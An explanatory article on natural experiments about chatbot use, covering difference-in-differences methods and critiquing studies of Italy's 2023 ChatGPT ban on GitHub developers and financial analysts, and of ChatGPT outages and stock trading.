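# Natural experiments on chatbot use: bans, outages and staggered rollouts

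## How a ban, an outage or a staggered launch can reveal an effect

A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that changes access to something for some people and not for others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. Economists use such events when they cannot run their own trial. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have applied this approach to generative AI, software that produces text, code and other material on request. When a government blocks a chatbot, a chatbot's servers fail, or a firm gives a tool to one office months before the next, otherwise similar people temporarily differ in whether they can use it. Researchers can use that difference to estimate how the tool affects people's work or learning.

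### Why users and non-users make a poor comparison

People who choose to use a chatbot often differed from non-users beforehand, so simply comparing the two groups can mislead. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025), which matched a survey of 18,000 Danish workers to official registers, reports that ChatGPT users earned slightly more than other workers before ChatGPT arrived. Women were 16 percentage points less likely to have used it for work. Anyone who compared the two groups' pay afterwards would find a gap and might well credit it to the chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked at changes in Danish earnings instead and found no effect; their estimates rule out one larger than 2% two years after the launch.

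Comparing users with non-users can also make a tool look worse than it is. This would happen at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found that customer service agents with poorer ratings and slower chats used an AI assistant more. On a shopping platform, adopters of an AI assistant already spent more than twice as many minutes logged in as everyone else, according to *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026), partly because heavy shoppers come across the assistant's button more often. Adopters there were also older and more often women, whereas users of general-purpose chatbots are usually younger and more often men.

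So there is no standard correction. Researchers can adjust for recorded factors such as age, sex or past pay, but records seldom include an upcoming deadline or a recent rise in ambition.

### Three kinds of event

A legal block removes access for everyone in a territory at once, however much they used the tool. It can last for weeks, as when ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from March 31 to April 28, 2023. Neighbouring countries keep access, so researchers can compare them with the blocked territory.

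An outage also takes access away, usually for hours, and often from customers all over the world, so there may be no unaffected country to use for comparison. Researchers instead compare people who relied on the service with people who relied on it little or not at all, or the hours of the failure with similar hours on other days. Such a short interruption can reveal effects on outcomes that respond quickly, but little about skills that take months to build. Heavy demand can itself cause an outage, and if people are unusually busy when the service fails, their busyness may also affect the outcome being studied.

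In a staggered launch, some countries or workers get access earlier than others, and they generally keep it. Researchers can therefore study effects over a much longer period than with a ban or an outage. But a company may not have picked the early group at random. The comparison group also shrinks as the later groups get the tool, which causes errors in standard regressions.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Italian block, argues that a sudden loss of access gives a cleaner estimate than gradual adoption, because adoption is correlated with skill, motivation and the demands of a project. This is right about selection, but losing a tool is different from never having had it. A programmer who has relied on a chatbot for months may do worse in her first week without it than she did before she started using it, and she may keep some of what she learned from it.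 Some methods for studying access that switches on and off assume "no carryover", meaning that past access does not affect present outcomes (Baker and colleagues, *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs*, 2025). That is a strong assumption for a tool that people learn from.

### The calculation

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing two possible outcomes for the same person at the same time. Suppose Y(1) is a developer's output in April if her country blocks the chatbot, and Y(0) is her output that same April if it does not. These are her potential outcomes, and the effect of the block on her is Y(1) − Y(0). If the block happens, researchers cannot observe her Y(0), and more data will not recover it. They therefore try to estimate the average effect on everyone exposed to the event, called the "average treatment effect on the treated", which still requires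 an estimate of the average Y(0) for those people.

Difference-in-differences supplies one. The method is old: Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace it to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s, and they call it the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences today. The estimate is

(affected group after − affected group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before).

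In an invented example, one country blocks a chatbot for four weeks and its neighbour does not. The figures are the average number of tasks a developer finishes in four weeks.

| | Before the block | During the block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked country | 98 | 94 | −4 |
| Neighbouring country | 60 | 62 | +2 |

After the block, developers in the blocked country finished 94 tasks, down from 98, while those in the neighbouring country finished 2 more than before. The estimated effect is therefore −4 − 2 = −6 tasks. If the number had risen by 2 in the blocked country too, its developers would have finished 98 + 2 = 100 tasks, so the block reduced their output by 6%.

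Simpler comparisons give the wrong answer here. Comparing the blocked country's output before and during the block shows a loss of only 4, because the general rise in April offsets part of the ban's effect. Comparing the two countries only during the block gives 94 for the blocked country and 62 for the other, which would wrongly suggest that the ban raised output by about half.

### What has to be true

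The step from 98 to 100 assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. The blocked country's developers can be far more productive, as they are in the table, as long as their advantage would have stayed the same size. In *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain that selection bias, which comes from who ends up in which group, does not distort the estimate if it is equal in both periods. Anything else that affects only one group during the event does distort it. Even a public holiday can do this, so Bonabi and colleagues adjust for each country's working days.

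"The same amount" can mean the same number of tasks or the same percentage. The neighbour's rise from 60 to 62 is 2 tasks, or 3.3%. If the blocked country would have had the same percentage rise, its developers would have reached about 101.3 tasks, and the loss is 7.2% instead of 6%. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about what would have happened without the block. The choice can matter a good deal when groups start far apart.

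No anticipation is the assumption that the event changed nothing before it began. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that this is trivially true if taken literally, since causes come before their effects. In practice, researchers worry that people will react to the news that a change is planned. Suppose a firm tells its staff in May that an AI assistant will arrive in June. Some will put off tedious jobs until then, so output dips in May and jumps in June, and the estimate overstates the assistant's effect. Baker and colleagues suggest dating the event from the announcement. A sudden outage avoids the problem, because nobody can prepare for it.

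The calculation also works only if there is no spillover, meaning that one person's access does not affect the outcomes of people in the comparison group. Spillover can occur in software because projects cross borders. If developers in a neighboring country have to wait for blocked colleagues, their output falls too, which narrows the gap between the groups and makes the estimate too small. If they take over work that the blocked developers have dropped, the gap widens and the estimate is too large. The risk was small at Alibaba because agents worked independently and one agent's performance did not directly affect another's.

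### Event studies, and why a flat line is weak proof

Researchers can't check parallel trends during the event itself, but they can check whether the groups moved together earlier. They usually do this with an event study, which estimates a difference-in-differences separately for each period before and after the event. On the graph, time runs along the bottom, and the last period before the event is usually the zero point. Each dot shows the gap between the groups compared with that baseline, and a vertical bar through the dot shows the margin of error. In a reassuring graph, the dots lie close to zero before the event and move away from zero afterward.

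*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) follows 1,079 households that took up ChatGPT, week by week between October 2024 and July 2025, and compares each with households that had not yet started. A joint test on the weeks before adoption passed by the usual standard, with a p-value of 0.295. This means that gaps at least as large as those observed would occur by chance about three times in ten if the groups were following the same trend. But the households chose when to start, and some had used ChatGPT occasionally before their recorded adoption week. If a new job led someone to begin using ChatGPT and to search the web differently in the same week, the earlier weeks would show no sign of the problem.

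Roth and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with an example from the economists Ariella Kahn-Lang and Kevin Lang. Boys and girls grow at much the same pace until about 13, the age at which Jewish boys have their bar mitzvah, and then diverge. An event study comparing the heights of Jewish boys and girls would show flat earlier trends and a striking rise after the bar mitzvah, even though the ceremony has no effect on height.

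The test can also miss a drift large enough to produce a false effect. Suppose an event has no effect, but the two groups drift apart at a steady rate. The gap one period before the baseline is then as large as the gap one period after it. If both estimates are equally precise, a drift that the test detects only half the time will also produce a false "effect" half the time, ten times the 5% error rate that researchers normally accept. In simulations modelled on papers from three leading economics journals, Roth found that drifts with a 50% chance of being detected often created a bias as large as the published effect. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports that with 1,000 units and a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period, the test detected the drift in 63% of simulated studies.

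Selecting studies that pass the test can even increase bias. When a study passes despite a real drift, random noise happened to mask the drift, and the same noise carries over into the estimate for the later periods. Publishing only studies that pass therefore protects less than it seems to, particularly against small drifts.

*Making Event Study Plots Honest* (2025) calls it statistically invalid to treat margins of error that include zero as evidence for parallel trends. It is better to start by assuming that the earlier drift was large, and drop that assumption only if the data show that it was small. Another approach is to allow for some drift and calculate how much it could change the estimate. If the two countries in the table never drifted apart by more than one task from one period to the next before the block, a cautious reader might allow for one task of drift during it. The estimate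 of −6 then becomes a range from −7 to −5, before any allowance for sampling error. Neither approach proves that trends would have stayed parallel. Flat earlier trends make this more likely, but how much more depends on how precise the estimates are and whether anything else happened at the same time as the block.

### From access to use

The 6% in the table is the average effect of having access to a tool across everyone in the group, whether or not they use it (statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect). It is the right number for a government considering a block. It is a poor measure of how the tool affects the people who use it, because it spreads their gains or losses over everyone in the group. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which a hospital offered patients a chatbot before their consultation, and patients used it ahead of only 998 of 5,828 visits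 (17.1%). If the chatbot made a difference only in those visits, the average effect over all visits would be about a sixth as large as the effect in those 998.

The effect of use is the average effect on people whose use changed because their access changed (the local average treatment effect). It equals the change in the outcome divided by the change in the share of people using the tool. If a block cuts a group's output by 6% and the share using the tool by 20 percentage points, the effect is 6% ÷ 0.20 = 30%. In a group of 100 people who each produce one unit, output falls by 6 units and 20 people stop using the tool. If the loss falls only on those 20, they lose an average of 0.3 units each.

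In an experiment in early 2024, Alibaba randomly chose 2,895 of 5,940 agents to receive the assistant for four weeks. Access shortened the time agents took to identify a customer's problem by 8.2%. On an average working day, agents with access used the assistant's suggestions in about 29% of their chats. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives 29% less time per chat with the assistant. Ni and colleagues' full estimate is 32.3%, using random access as an instrument (something that changes use of the tool and affects the outcome in no other way).

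The division gives the right answer only if the block doesn't harm non-users. If non-users suffer 3 of the 6 lost units, perhaps because they are waiting for a colleague's code, the true loss per affected user is 15%, half of what the division gives. Ni and colleagues could test for a similar effect on non-users because they knew which agents had the assistant but never used it. Access made no statistically significant difference to those agents. Researchers studying a national ban can run the same check only if they have records of who used the chatbot beforehand.

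The 30% is a share of an average person's output, so it can misstate how much of their own work the affected users lost. If those 20 users each normally produce 1.5 units, they lose 6 of their 30 units, and each loses 20% of her own output.

If use also changes in the comparison group, the estimate can be badly wrong, as *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2015) showed. Suppose that after a launch, use rises by 30 points in the launch country and, for other reasons, by 10 points in the comparison country. New users gain 10% in the launch country and 40% in the comparison country, so average output rises by 3% and 4% respectively. The difference is −1%, and dividing it by the 20-point difference in use gives an estimated effect of −5%, even though the tool helped every new user. The division works if new users in both countries gain equally and the benefit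 to people who already had the tool stays constant over time. The second condition is doubtful for chatbots, because their makers keep replacing the underlying model. *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2024) sets out a design that doesn't require constant benefits, but it assumes that use, too, would have followed parallel trends. Having a comparison group whose use barely changes is better than relying on any of these corrections.

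### What circumvention does to the sum

Circumvention means getting around a block with a virtual private network (VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country), the Tor network (which hides where a connection comes from) or a substitute tool. Suppose that 30 of the 100 people used the chatbot before the block and 10 of them continue through a VPN. Use falls by 20 percentage points, and dividing the group's 6% loss by 0.20 still gives the correct figure of 30% for those who stopped. A researcher who doesn't know about the VPNs will assume that all 30 lost the tool, divide 6% by 0.30 and report 20%, which is too low. The 6% also understates the effect of a ban that nobody could evade. If the 10 evaders would have lost as much as the others, the group's loss under such a ban would have been 9%. It could have been larger, because people who took the trouble to evade the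 block may well have had more to lose.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPN use can only make their estimate too small. This holds for the effect of access, measured against a ban nobody could evade. But dividing the total loss by the number of people who stopped using the chatbot can overestimate their loss, because it also counts output that VPN users lose to slow connections. Suppose 20 people stop, losing 27.5% of their output each, and 10 others use VPNs and lose 5% each. The division attributes both losses to the 20 who stopped and gives 30%.

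Substitute tools change what the estimate measures. If 8 of the 20 people who stop using ChatGPT switch to another chatbot that serves them just as well, the other 12 bear the whole loss, at 50% each. ChatGPT use has fallen by 20 points, and use of any chatbot by 12. Dividing the total loss by 20 gives the average effect of losing ChatGPT when alternatives exist, while dividing it by 12 gives the effect of having no chatbot at all.

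## Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban and software developers

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' credit cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation, and on March 30 its president signed an emergency order against OpenAI. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a later decision in the case, lists the suspected violations. The Garante believed that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training its models on them. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

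The ban had nothing to do with how much Italian programmers were producing, so economists treated it as a natural experiment. Some studied financial analysts, but the largest body of evidence concerns software developers.

The order restricted OpenAI's processing of personal data from people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking users in the country, according to IRIS Legal Observations, a publication of the European Audiovisual Observatory. *Raccolta illecita di dati, dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), a report by the news agency AGI, carried the announcement on Friday, March 31. The order took effect immediately, so the first working week without ChatGPT began on Monday, April 3.

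The assumption of no anticipation is safer for the start of the ban than for its end. Nobody could prepare for the loss of ChatGPT, but from mid-April a developer could reasonably expect to have it back within about two weeks. The Garante met OpenAI's managers by video on April 5, then set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante Privacy, 2023). It promised to suspend the restriction once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by April 30. OpenAI wrote on April 28 that it had met them, and ChatGPT came back the same day.

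### What Italians could still use

The block covered both the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and the paid version, which ran on GPT-4. It did not affect GitHub Copilot, a paid assistant that at the time only completed code as the programmer typed. To see whether developers had switched to Copilot, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that it fully supported with projects in languages that it didn't. Output fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. They conclude that few developers switched. But switching would also make output fall less in the first group, and the estimates are too imprecise to show whether it happened.

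Researchers disagree about whether rival chatbots were available in Italy during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky, whose two papers on the ban appear below, write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible there. Bonabi and colleagues write that both launched in Europe after the ban, Bard in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, and conclude that developers had no general-purpose alternative. The launch dates support Bonabi and colleagues on Bard and Claude, but their check leaves out Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had launched in February 2023.

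People could also evade the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, looked for signs of this in Google searches and Tor use. They used a synthetic control, which predicts what would have happened in Italy without the ban from data on other EU countries. On April 3, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points above the prediction, on a scale where 100 is the country's busiest day in the period. The excess faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points that firewalls find harder to recognise, rose by about 9%, while use of the ordinary Tor network hardly changed.

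These figures cover everyone online in Italy, and people who searched for VPNs did not necessarily connect to ChatGPT. Many employers also forbid VPNs and Tor on office machines, so freelancers probably got around the block more easily than employees did. Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the first week of the ban, reasoning that few people would have set up a VPN so soon. But searches peaked on the first working day, so more people may have evaded the ban that week than the researchers assumed.

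### Three estimates from one website

All three studies use data from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub records the time of every public action, including commits (saved changes), pull requests (proposals to add code to a project), closed issues (reported problems marked as finished) and releases (versions ready for others to download). Researchers took each developer's country from their profile.

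The records leave out private projects. Italian developers in Bonabi and colleagues' matched sample contributed to these at least as often as they made public commits. The records also don't show who used ChatGPT, so all three studies estimate the effect of having access to it rather than of using it.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | Kreitmeir and Raschky, second paper | Bonabi and colleagues |
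|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2023 | June 2024 | June 2025 |
| Developers | 8,193 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period before the ban | 2 days | 4 days | 8 weeks |
| Period during the ban | 2 days | 4 days | 4 weeks |
| Main measure | Whether a developer released software that day | Whether a developer did anything productive that day | Weekly number of commits, pull requests and new projects |
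| Main result | Down by half among users who listed an organisation | No clear change overall, a rise among newer users | Down 6.4% |

Kreitmeir and Raschky finished their first paper while the ban was still in force. They reported in its summary that Italian developers' output fell by about 50%, but that figure covers only releases. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the chance of a release on a given day fell by 0.012 over the first two working days, compared with an average of 0.024. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so the drop amounts to roughly 23 occasions on which a developer would otherwise have released something. Over the next three working days, the estimated change was close to zero. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change, nor did any measure for users who listed no organisation. Kreitmeir and Raschky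 suggest that developers lost time looking for a way around the block.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's second paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), supersedes the first and comes to a different conclusion. They no longer study releases separately, but count a day as productive if a developer made a commit, closed an issue or pull request, or released software. The share of productive days rose by 0.62 percentage points from an average of 23.14%, a relative increase of 2.7% that is well within the margin of error. Among developers who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, the share rose by about 8%, and a measure of accepted pull requests rose by 46%. Across all developers, the number of days on which they closed issues fell by about a third.

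Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that ChatGPT had been slowing less experienced programmers down by giving them faulty code. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. They also say the chatbot may simply have been a distraction. The benefit of losing access was short-lived, peaking two days into the working week and then shrinking.

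Bonabi and colleagues found almost the reverse, with Italian developers making 6.4% fewer commits, pull requests and new projects during the ban than expected from the comparison group (confidence interval about 2% to 10%). The drop was 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, and there was no drop among the most established quarter. Developers also started using 8.4% fewer programming languages that were new to them, although this estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

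### The same week, opposite signs

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the conflict to the length of the study. They say programming goes through cycles of design, writing and testing, so four days may be too short to see the effect. But their own weekly results count against this explanation. In the first week of the ban, Italian output was already 7.9% lower than in the week before, relative to France and Portugal. Kreitmeir and Raschky's second paper makes nearly the same comparison, using Monday to Thursday of each week, and finds a slight rise.

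A difference in measurement could explain part of this. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure counts a day with one commit the same as a day with fifty. Bonabi and colleagues count every commit, and commits make up about 90% of their total, so very active developers dominate the result. A 10% cut by someone who normally makes 100 commits lowers the total more than a 50% cut by someone who normally makes ten. The papers could both be right if the most prolific developers made fewer commits while occasional contributors carried on as before. But Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted actions, on a logarithmic scale that reduces the weight of the heaviest users, and still found no fall.

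The choice of model matters at least as much. In their main analysis, Kreitmeir and Raschky allow output in Italy and in the comparison countries to follow different straight-line trends across the eight days. This protects against a drift that began before the ban, but four days is very little data for estimating one. Without the separate trends, the rise in overall output nearly doubles to 5% and becomes clearly significant, while the fall in closed issues shrinks from 0.0045 to 0.0005 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe their results as stable under this change. That is largely true for less experienced users, but the finding about closed issues depends entirely on including the separate trends.

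Easter may also have distorted the results. In 2023 it fell on April 9, so the first working week of the ban was also the week before the holiday. Kreitmeir and Raschky left out Good Friday, which they describe as a public holiday in all four countries, although it is an ordinary working day in Italy and most of France. They kept Thursday, April 6, a holiday in most of Spain. If Spanish developers took that day off, Italians would seem to have become more productive by comparison. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report that their results hold when they drop any one comparison country, including Spain.

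Kreitmeir and Raschky also ran a placebo test, treating the ban as if it had begun in the week before Good Friday 2022. The estimated increase in less experienced Italians' productive days was 0.0159 that week, compared with 0.0193 in the real ban. They find this reassuring because the 2022 figure isn't statistically significant. But they had less than half as much data for that year, and the margin of error is wide enough to include an Easter effect as large as their main result. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer the ban over the holiday as the explanation.

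### Forty estimates and several kinds of novice

Each study also tests many outcomes in many groups of developers, which makes it more likely that some results will appear significant by chance. The second paper's main results cover ten outcomes in four overlapping groups. If the ban had no effect, about two of the forty estimates would pass the usual 5% test by chance, whereas four did. Kreitmeir and Raschky then applied a correction based on how extreme the most striking results would be if chance alone had produced all forty. Two results for less experienced users remained significant at the 5% level after the correction, the increase in accepted pull requests and an increase in the number of lines those requests added.

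These two findings are nearly the same, because both measures are zero on any day without an accepted pull request. The first is the proportion of a developer's proposals that project owners accept, which Kreitmeir and Raschky present as a measure of quality. It mostly reflects how often developers had any code accepted, since its average across all developers, 0.0359, is almost identical to the share of days with an accepted pull request, 0.0371. The rise in this measure therefore doesn't show that the code got better.

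Some of the rise may also have been a rebound. In a second placebo test, which set the start of the ban a week early, the measure of accepted pull requests fell significantly in Italy. Those days are also the baseline for the real estimate, so an unusually poor week before the ban would make an ordinary week afterwards look like an improvement.

Showing that an effect differs between groups requires testing the difference itself, because an effect of the same size can be significant in one group and not in another. In the first paper, releases fell by 0.011 both for users with more than 15 followers and for those with 15 or fewer. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that less-followed users drove the effect, but the fall was significant only for that group because its estimate was more precise. The evidence for a difference between users with and without an organisation is hardly stronger. The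 estimates are −0.012 and −0.003 respectively, each with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of 0.005. The difference of 0.009 has a standard error of about 0.007, so it could easily be due to chance.

Bonabi and colleagues test the difference between their experience groups and find it statistically significant for productivity (p = 0.032). They are less careful about programming languages. They report that, among users with a medium length of membership, the ban cut the uptake of new system programming languages by 50% and of specialised languages by 65%, though they warn that these percentages are based on very low starting numbers. In the full sample, only the fall for specialised languages remains, at 30%, and it is significant only at the 10% level.

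The three studies disagree most sharply about experience. In the first, releases fell most among people with older accounts. Newer users became more productive in the second and less productive in the third. All three measure experience by the age of a GitHub account, so they may count a veteran programmer with a new account as inexperienced. They also use different cut-offs: "less experienced" covers half of the developers in Kreitmeir and Raschky's second paper, including some with six years on the site, while Bonabi and colleagues' "novices" are the newest quarter. Both results could be correct if the ban helped people with three to six years on GitHub and hurt those with less, but Bonabi and colleagues found no gain in their middle group either.

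Higher output does not necessarily mean higher productivity, either. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that working hours did not change, but in their results the time between less experienced users' first and last action of the day grew by about eight minutes, from an average of 51. These developers may have produced more because they worked longer, or they may have worked the same hours while extra actions lengthened the recorded day.

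### A gain that appeared after access returned

Bonabi and colleagues also measured knowledge sharing, which they define as reviewing other people's pull requests, reporting issues and joining discussions. It did not change significantly during the ban. In the four weeks after ChatGPT returned, it was 9.6% higher than before the ban, and they present this in their summary as a benefit of access to ChatGPT.

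That reading has a problem, because Italians had ChatGPT both before the ban and after it. If access raises knowledge sharing by a fixed percentage, the increase is present in both periods, and the expected difference between them is zero. The authors suggest that the chatbot freed up time, some of which developers spent helping others, but it would have freed up just as much time in February, before the ban.

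If developers were instead catching up on reviews they had postponed, knowledge sharing should have dropped during the ban by about as much as it later rose. The estimated drop was 2.8%, and a drop of 9.6% lies at the edge of the margin of error. The ban might also have changed behaviour permanently, for instance if the publicity led more Italians to try ChatGPT once it came back. GitHub records can't confirm this, and such a change would be an effect of the ban rather than of access to ChatGPT.

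A French holiday may explain part of the increase in knowledge sharing after ChatGPT's return. The rise was significant in only one week, May 13 to 19, when knowledge sharing was 21% higher than in the last week before the ban. Without that week, the average increase falls from about 10% to about 6%. Thursday of that week was Ascension Day, a public holiday in France but not in Italy or Portugal, and four in five developers in the original comparison group were French. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the holiday itself, but not for the Friday that many French people take off to make a long weekend. This explanation isn't fully satisfying, because a long weekend should also have reduced French commits and so raised Italy's relative productivity, which was flat that week. The average increase could also be due to chance. Its p-value is about 0.04, and it is one of six main estimates, which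 Bonabi and colleagues don't correct for multiple comparisons. The 6.4% fall in productivity would remain significant after such a correction.

### How sure can anyone be with one treated country?

For their GitHub estimates, all three studies calculate standard errors "clustered by user". This allows for the fact that one developer's output on Monday resembles the same developer's output on Tuesday. It treats different developers as independent of each other, and that is doubtful when they all live in the same country. A national strike, a long weekend or the deadline for a large public contract can affect thousands of Italians at once. In simplified form,

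estimated change = effect of the ban + (Italy's own shock − comparison countries' shock) + noise from individual developers.

Adding more developers shrinks the last term towards zero, but not the middle term, because the treated group still contains only one country, Italy. A study with 88,000 users can therefore report a small margin of error that leaves out a large source of uncertainty.

The standard error on Bonabi and colleagues' 6.4% estimate is about 2.2 percentage points. If Italian output also typically drifts 3 points from the comparison group's between periods, for reasons unconnected with ChatGPT, the combined standard error is √(2.2² + 3²) ≈ 3.7 points. The estimate is then only 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the two or so that researchers normally require.

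Three points may well be realistic. Simple averages of Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates show Italy's output, relative to the comparison group, falling by 4.7% from the first four weeks of their data to the next four, both before the ban. It fell by another 4.0% when the ban began and rose by 5.8% after the ban ended. Part of the first fall may be noise from individual developers, and none of the early weekly estimates is significant on its own, but that fall is as large as the one at the start of the ban. The recovery is better evidence of an effect, because a steady decline would have continued into May. Italy's relative output during the ban was about 5% lower than the average of the four weeks before it and the four weeks after it.

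A permutation test would measure the ordinary fluctuations directly. The researcher pretends that France lost ChatGPT on March 31, compares it with the other countries and records the false "effect". The researcher then repeats this for Spain, Poland and so on. The ban is a more credible cause if Italy's change is larger than nearly all of the false ones, but not if several countries that kept ChatGPT show changes of 6%. None of the three papers reports such a test for its GitHub results.

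The test needs many countries because, even if Italy ranks first, the p-value can't be lower than one divided by the number of countries. That minimum is one in three for Bonabi and colleagues and one in four for Kreitmeir and Raschky's second paper. Reaching 5% requires at least 20 countries. The European Union has 27 members, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had already gathered data on most of them for their work on VPN searches and Tor. Malta and Luxembourg have few developers, so their averages vary more than Italy's, and a fair ranking would have to account for that.

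Placebo tests can also use false ban dates. Kreitmeir and Raschky ran two, but two false bans give little evidence of how often a gap of this size appears without a ban. GitHub's public records go back more than a decade, so researchers could test false bans in dozens of other months and in the week before every Easter.

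## Financial analysts and traders when ChatGPT was blocked or down

Stock analysts in Milan and London often cover the same Italian company, but only those in Milan lost access to ChatGPT during Italy's ban in April 2023. This allows a comparison that GitHub's records do not. The first paper to use the ban this way also studied share prices, and its authors' university publicised the share-price results.

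### A 9% loss in market value

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether Italy's ChatGPT ban lowered the share prices of the Italian companies most exposed to it. They measured exposure by how much of an industry's work ChatGPT can do or speed up. Information companies and professional services score high. A portfolio that held the more exposed industries and bet against the less exposed ones lost 1.5% in the three days after the ban was announced, and had lost 5.48% by the time the ban ended. They then matched the Italian companies with European ones of similar size and profitability in the same industry. In a difference-in-differences analysis of this sample, exposed Italian firms lost about 9% of their market value during the ban, relative to less exposed ones. Small and young companies lost more.

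A 9% fall is far more than a month without a chatbot should cause. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, one month's profit is 1/180 of its value, or less than 0.6%. Even a company that earned nothing in April should have lost only about that much. Either investors expected lasting damage, or something else pushed these shares down.

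Bertomeu and colleagues lean towards lasting damage, because exposed companies' shares did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT came back. They suggest that investors still feared regulation. But the matched companies faced the same European rules, so the fear would have to concern Italy in particular. The timing is also hard to explain, because most of the loss came after the first three days, in weeks when the Garante was setting out how OpenAI could restore the service. That should have been good news for exposed companies.

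They also checked whether exposed companies react more to any bad news about Italy. When the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt in August 2022, those companies did not show a similar fall. This makes general country risk a less likely explanation, but does not rule out other news about Italian technology and consulting firms in April 2023. Only one country had a ban, so the same uncertainty weakens both this study and the GitHub studies.

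The 9% is also a difference between two groups of companies, and the Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant change. Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023) nevertheless said in its headline that the ban had hurt businesses and the economy. Its text said the ban had reduced firms' productivity, but the working paper measured share prices, not output.

The peer-reviewed article appeared in August 2025 under a different title, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It focuses on analysts, and its abstract does not include the 9% figure, so it is safest to cite that figure as a working-paper result.

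### Two analysts, one company

Bertomeu and colleagues used the country codes of analysts' office phone numbers to identify who had lost access. They then compared Italian and foreign analysts covering the same company. In an invented example, a group of analysts in Milan and a group in London each issue ten forecasts about a company in March. In April the company warns of lower profits, which gives both groups a reason to revise. The London analysts issue 14 forecasts that month and the Milan analysts issue 11. The estimated effect of the ban is Milan's increase minus London's, or 1 − 4 = −3 forecasts.

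When two analysts cover the same company, its news reaches both, so anything that changes their output equally cancels out. The comparison of share prices doesn't control for company news in this way, because a German software company of the same size has different customers and can have bad weeks at different times.

Events that affect only analysts in Italy do not cancel out, such as the April 25 national holiday, which is an ordinary working day in London. Two other results make a holiday an unlikely explanation. Software that detects AI-written text showed Italian analysts using AI less during the ban. The GitHub studies lacked such direct evidence of a change in use. Detection software makes many mistakes, but a steady rate of false alarms would largely cancel in a comparison over time. The effects were also larger among analysts with a technical background and among those whose earlier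 reports looked more like AI-assisted writing. There is no obvious reason a holiday would affect them more than their colleagues.

Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts while ChatGPT was blocked, and forecast accuracy fell. Accuracy could have fallen because individual analysts did worse or because the better ones published less. Analysts also relied more on industry-wide information, as one would expect if they had less time to read each company's documents. Few analysts are freelancers, so they probably got around the block less often than programmers did.

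The ban also seems to have affected investors. Bid-ask spreads on Italian shares widened while it was in force. The spread is the gap between the lowest price a seller will accept and the highest price a buyer will pay, and it tends to widen when dealers fear that the other party knows more than they do. Share prices also reacted more strongly to earnings announcements, which suggests that less of the news had reached the market beforehand. These results are less certain than the comparison between analysts because they compare Italian shares with others. But spreads widened less for companies with more foreign shareholders, who still had access to ChatGPT.

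### Eight failures in 2023

Outages recur, so researchers can repeat the experiment. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines American share trading during eight major ChatGPT outages. They occurred during trading hours between February and August 2023 and lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell significantly during the outages.

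Two articles from the researchers' own university give different estimates of how much trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts the drop at roughly 10% of average volume, while Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts it at roughly 6%. Either figure is large for a product that was less than a year old. If the investors who relied on ChatGPT halved their trading during an outage, a 10% drop would mean they normally accounted for a fifth of all trading.

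Trading volume began to fall only about 30 minutes after an outage started. Cheng and colleagues infer that investors were not using ChatGPT to place orders, since those would have stopped at once. The delay makes more sense if investors use it to read and summarise information, because they would first finish acting on what they had already read and then have less to act on. Volume also fell more for companies that had published news shortly before or during the outage, and for those with a larger share of their stock owned by institutions that trade frequently.

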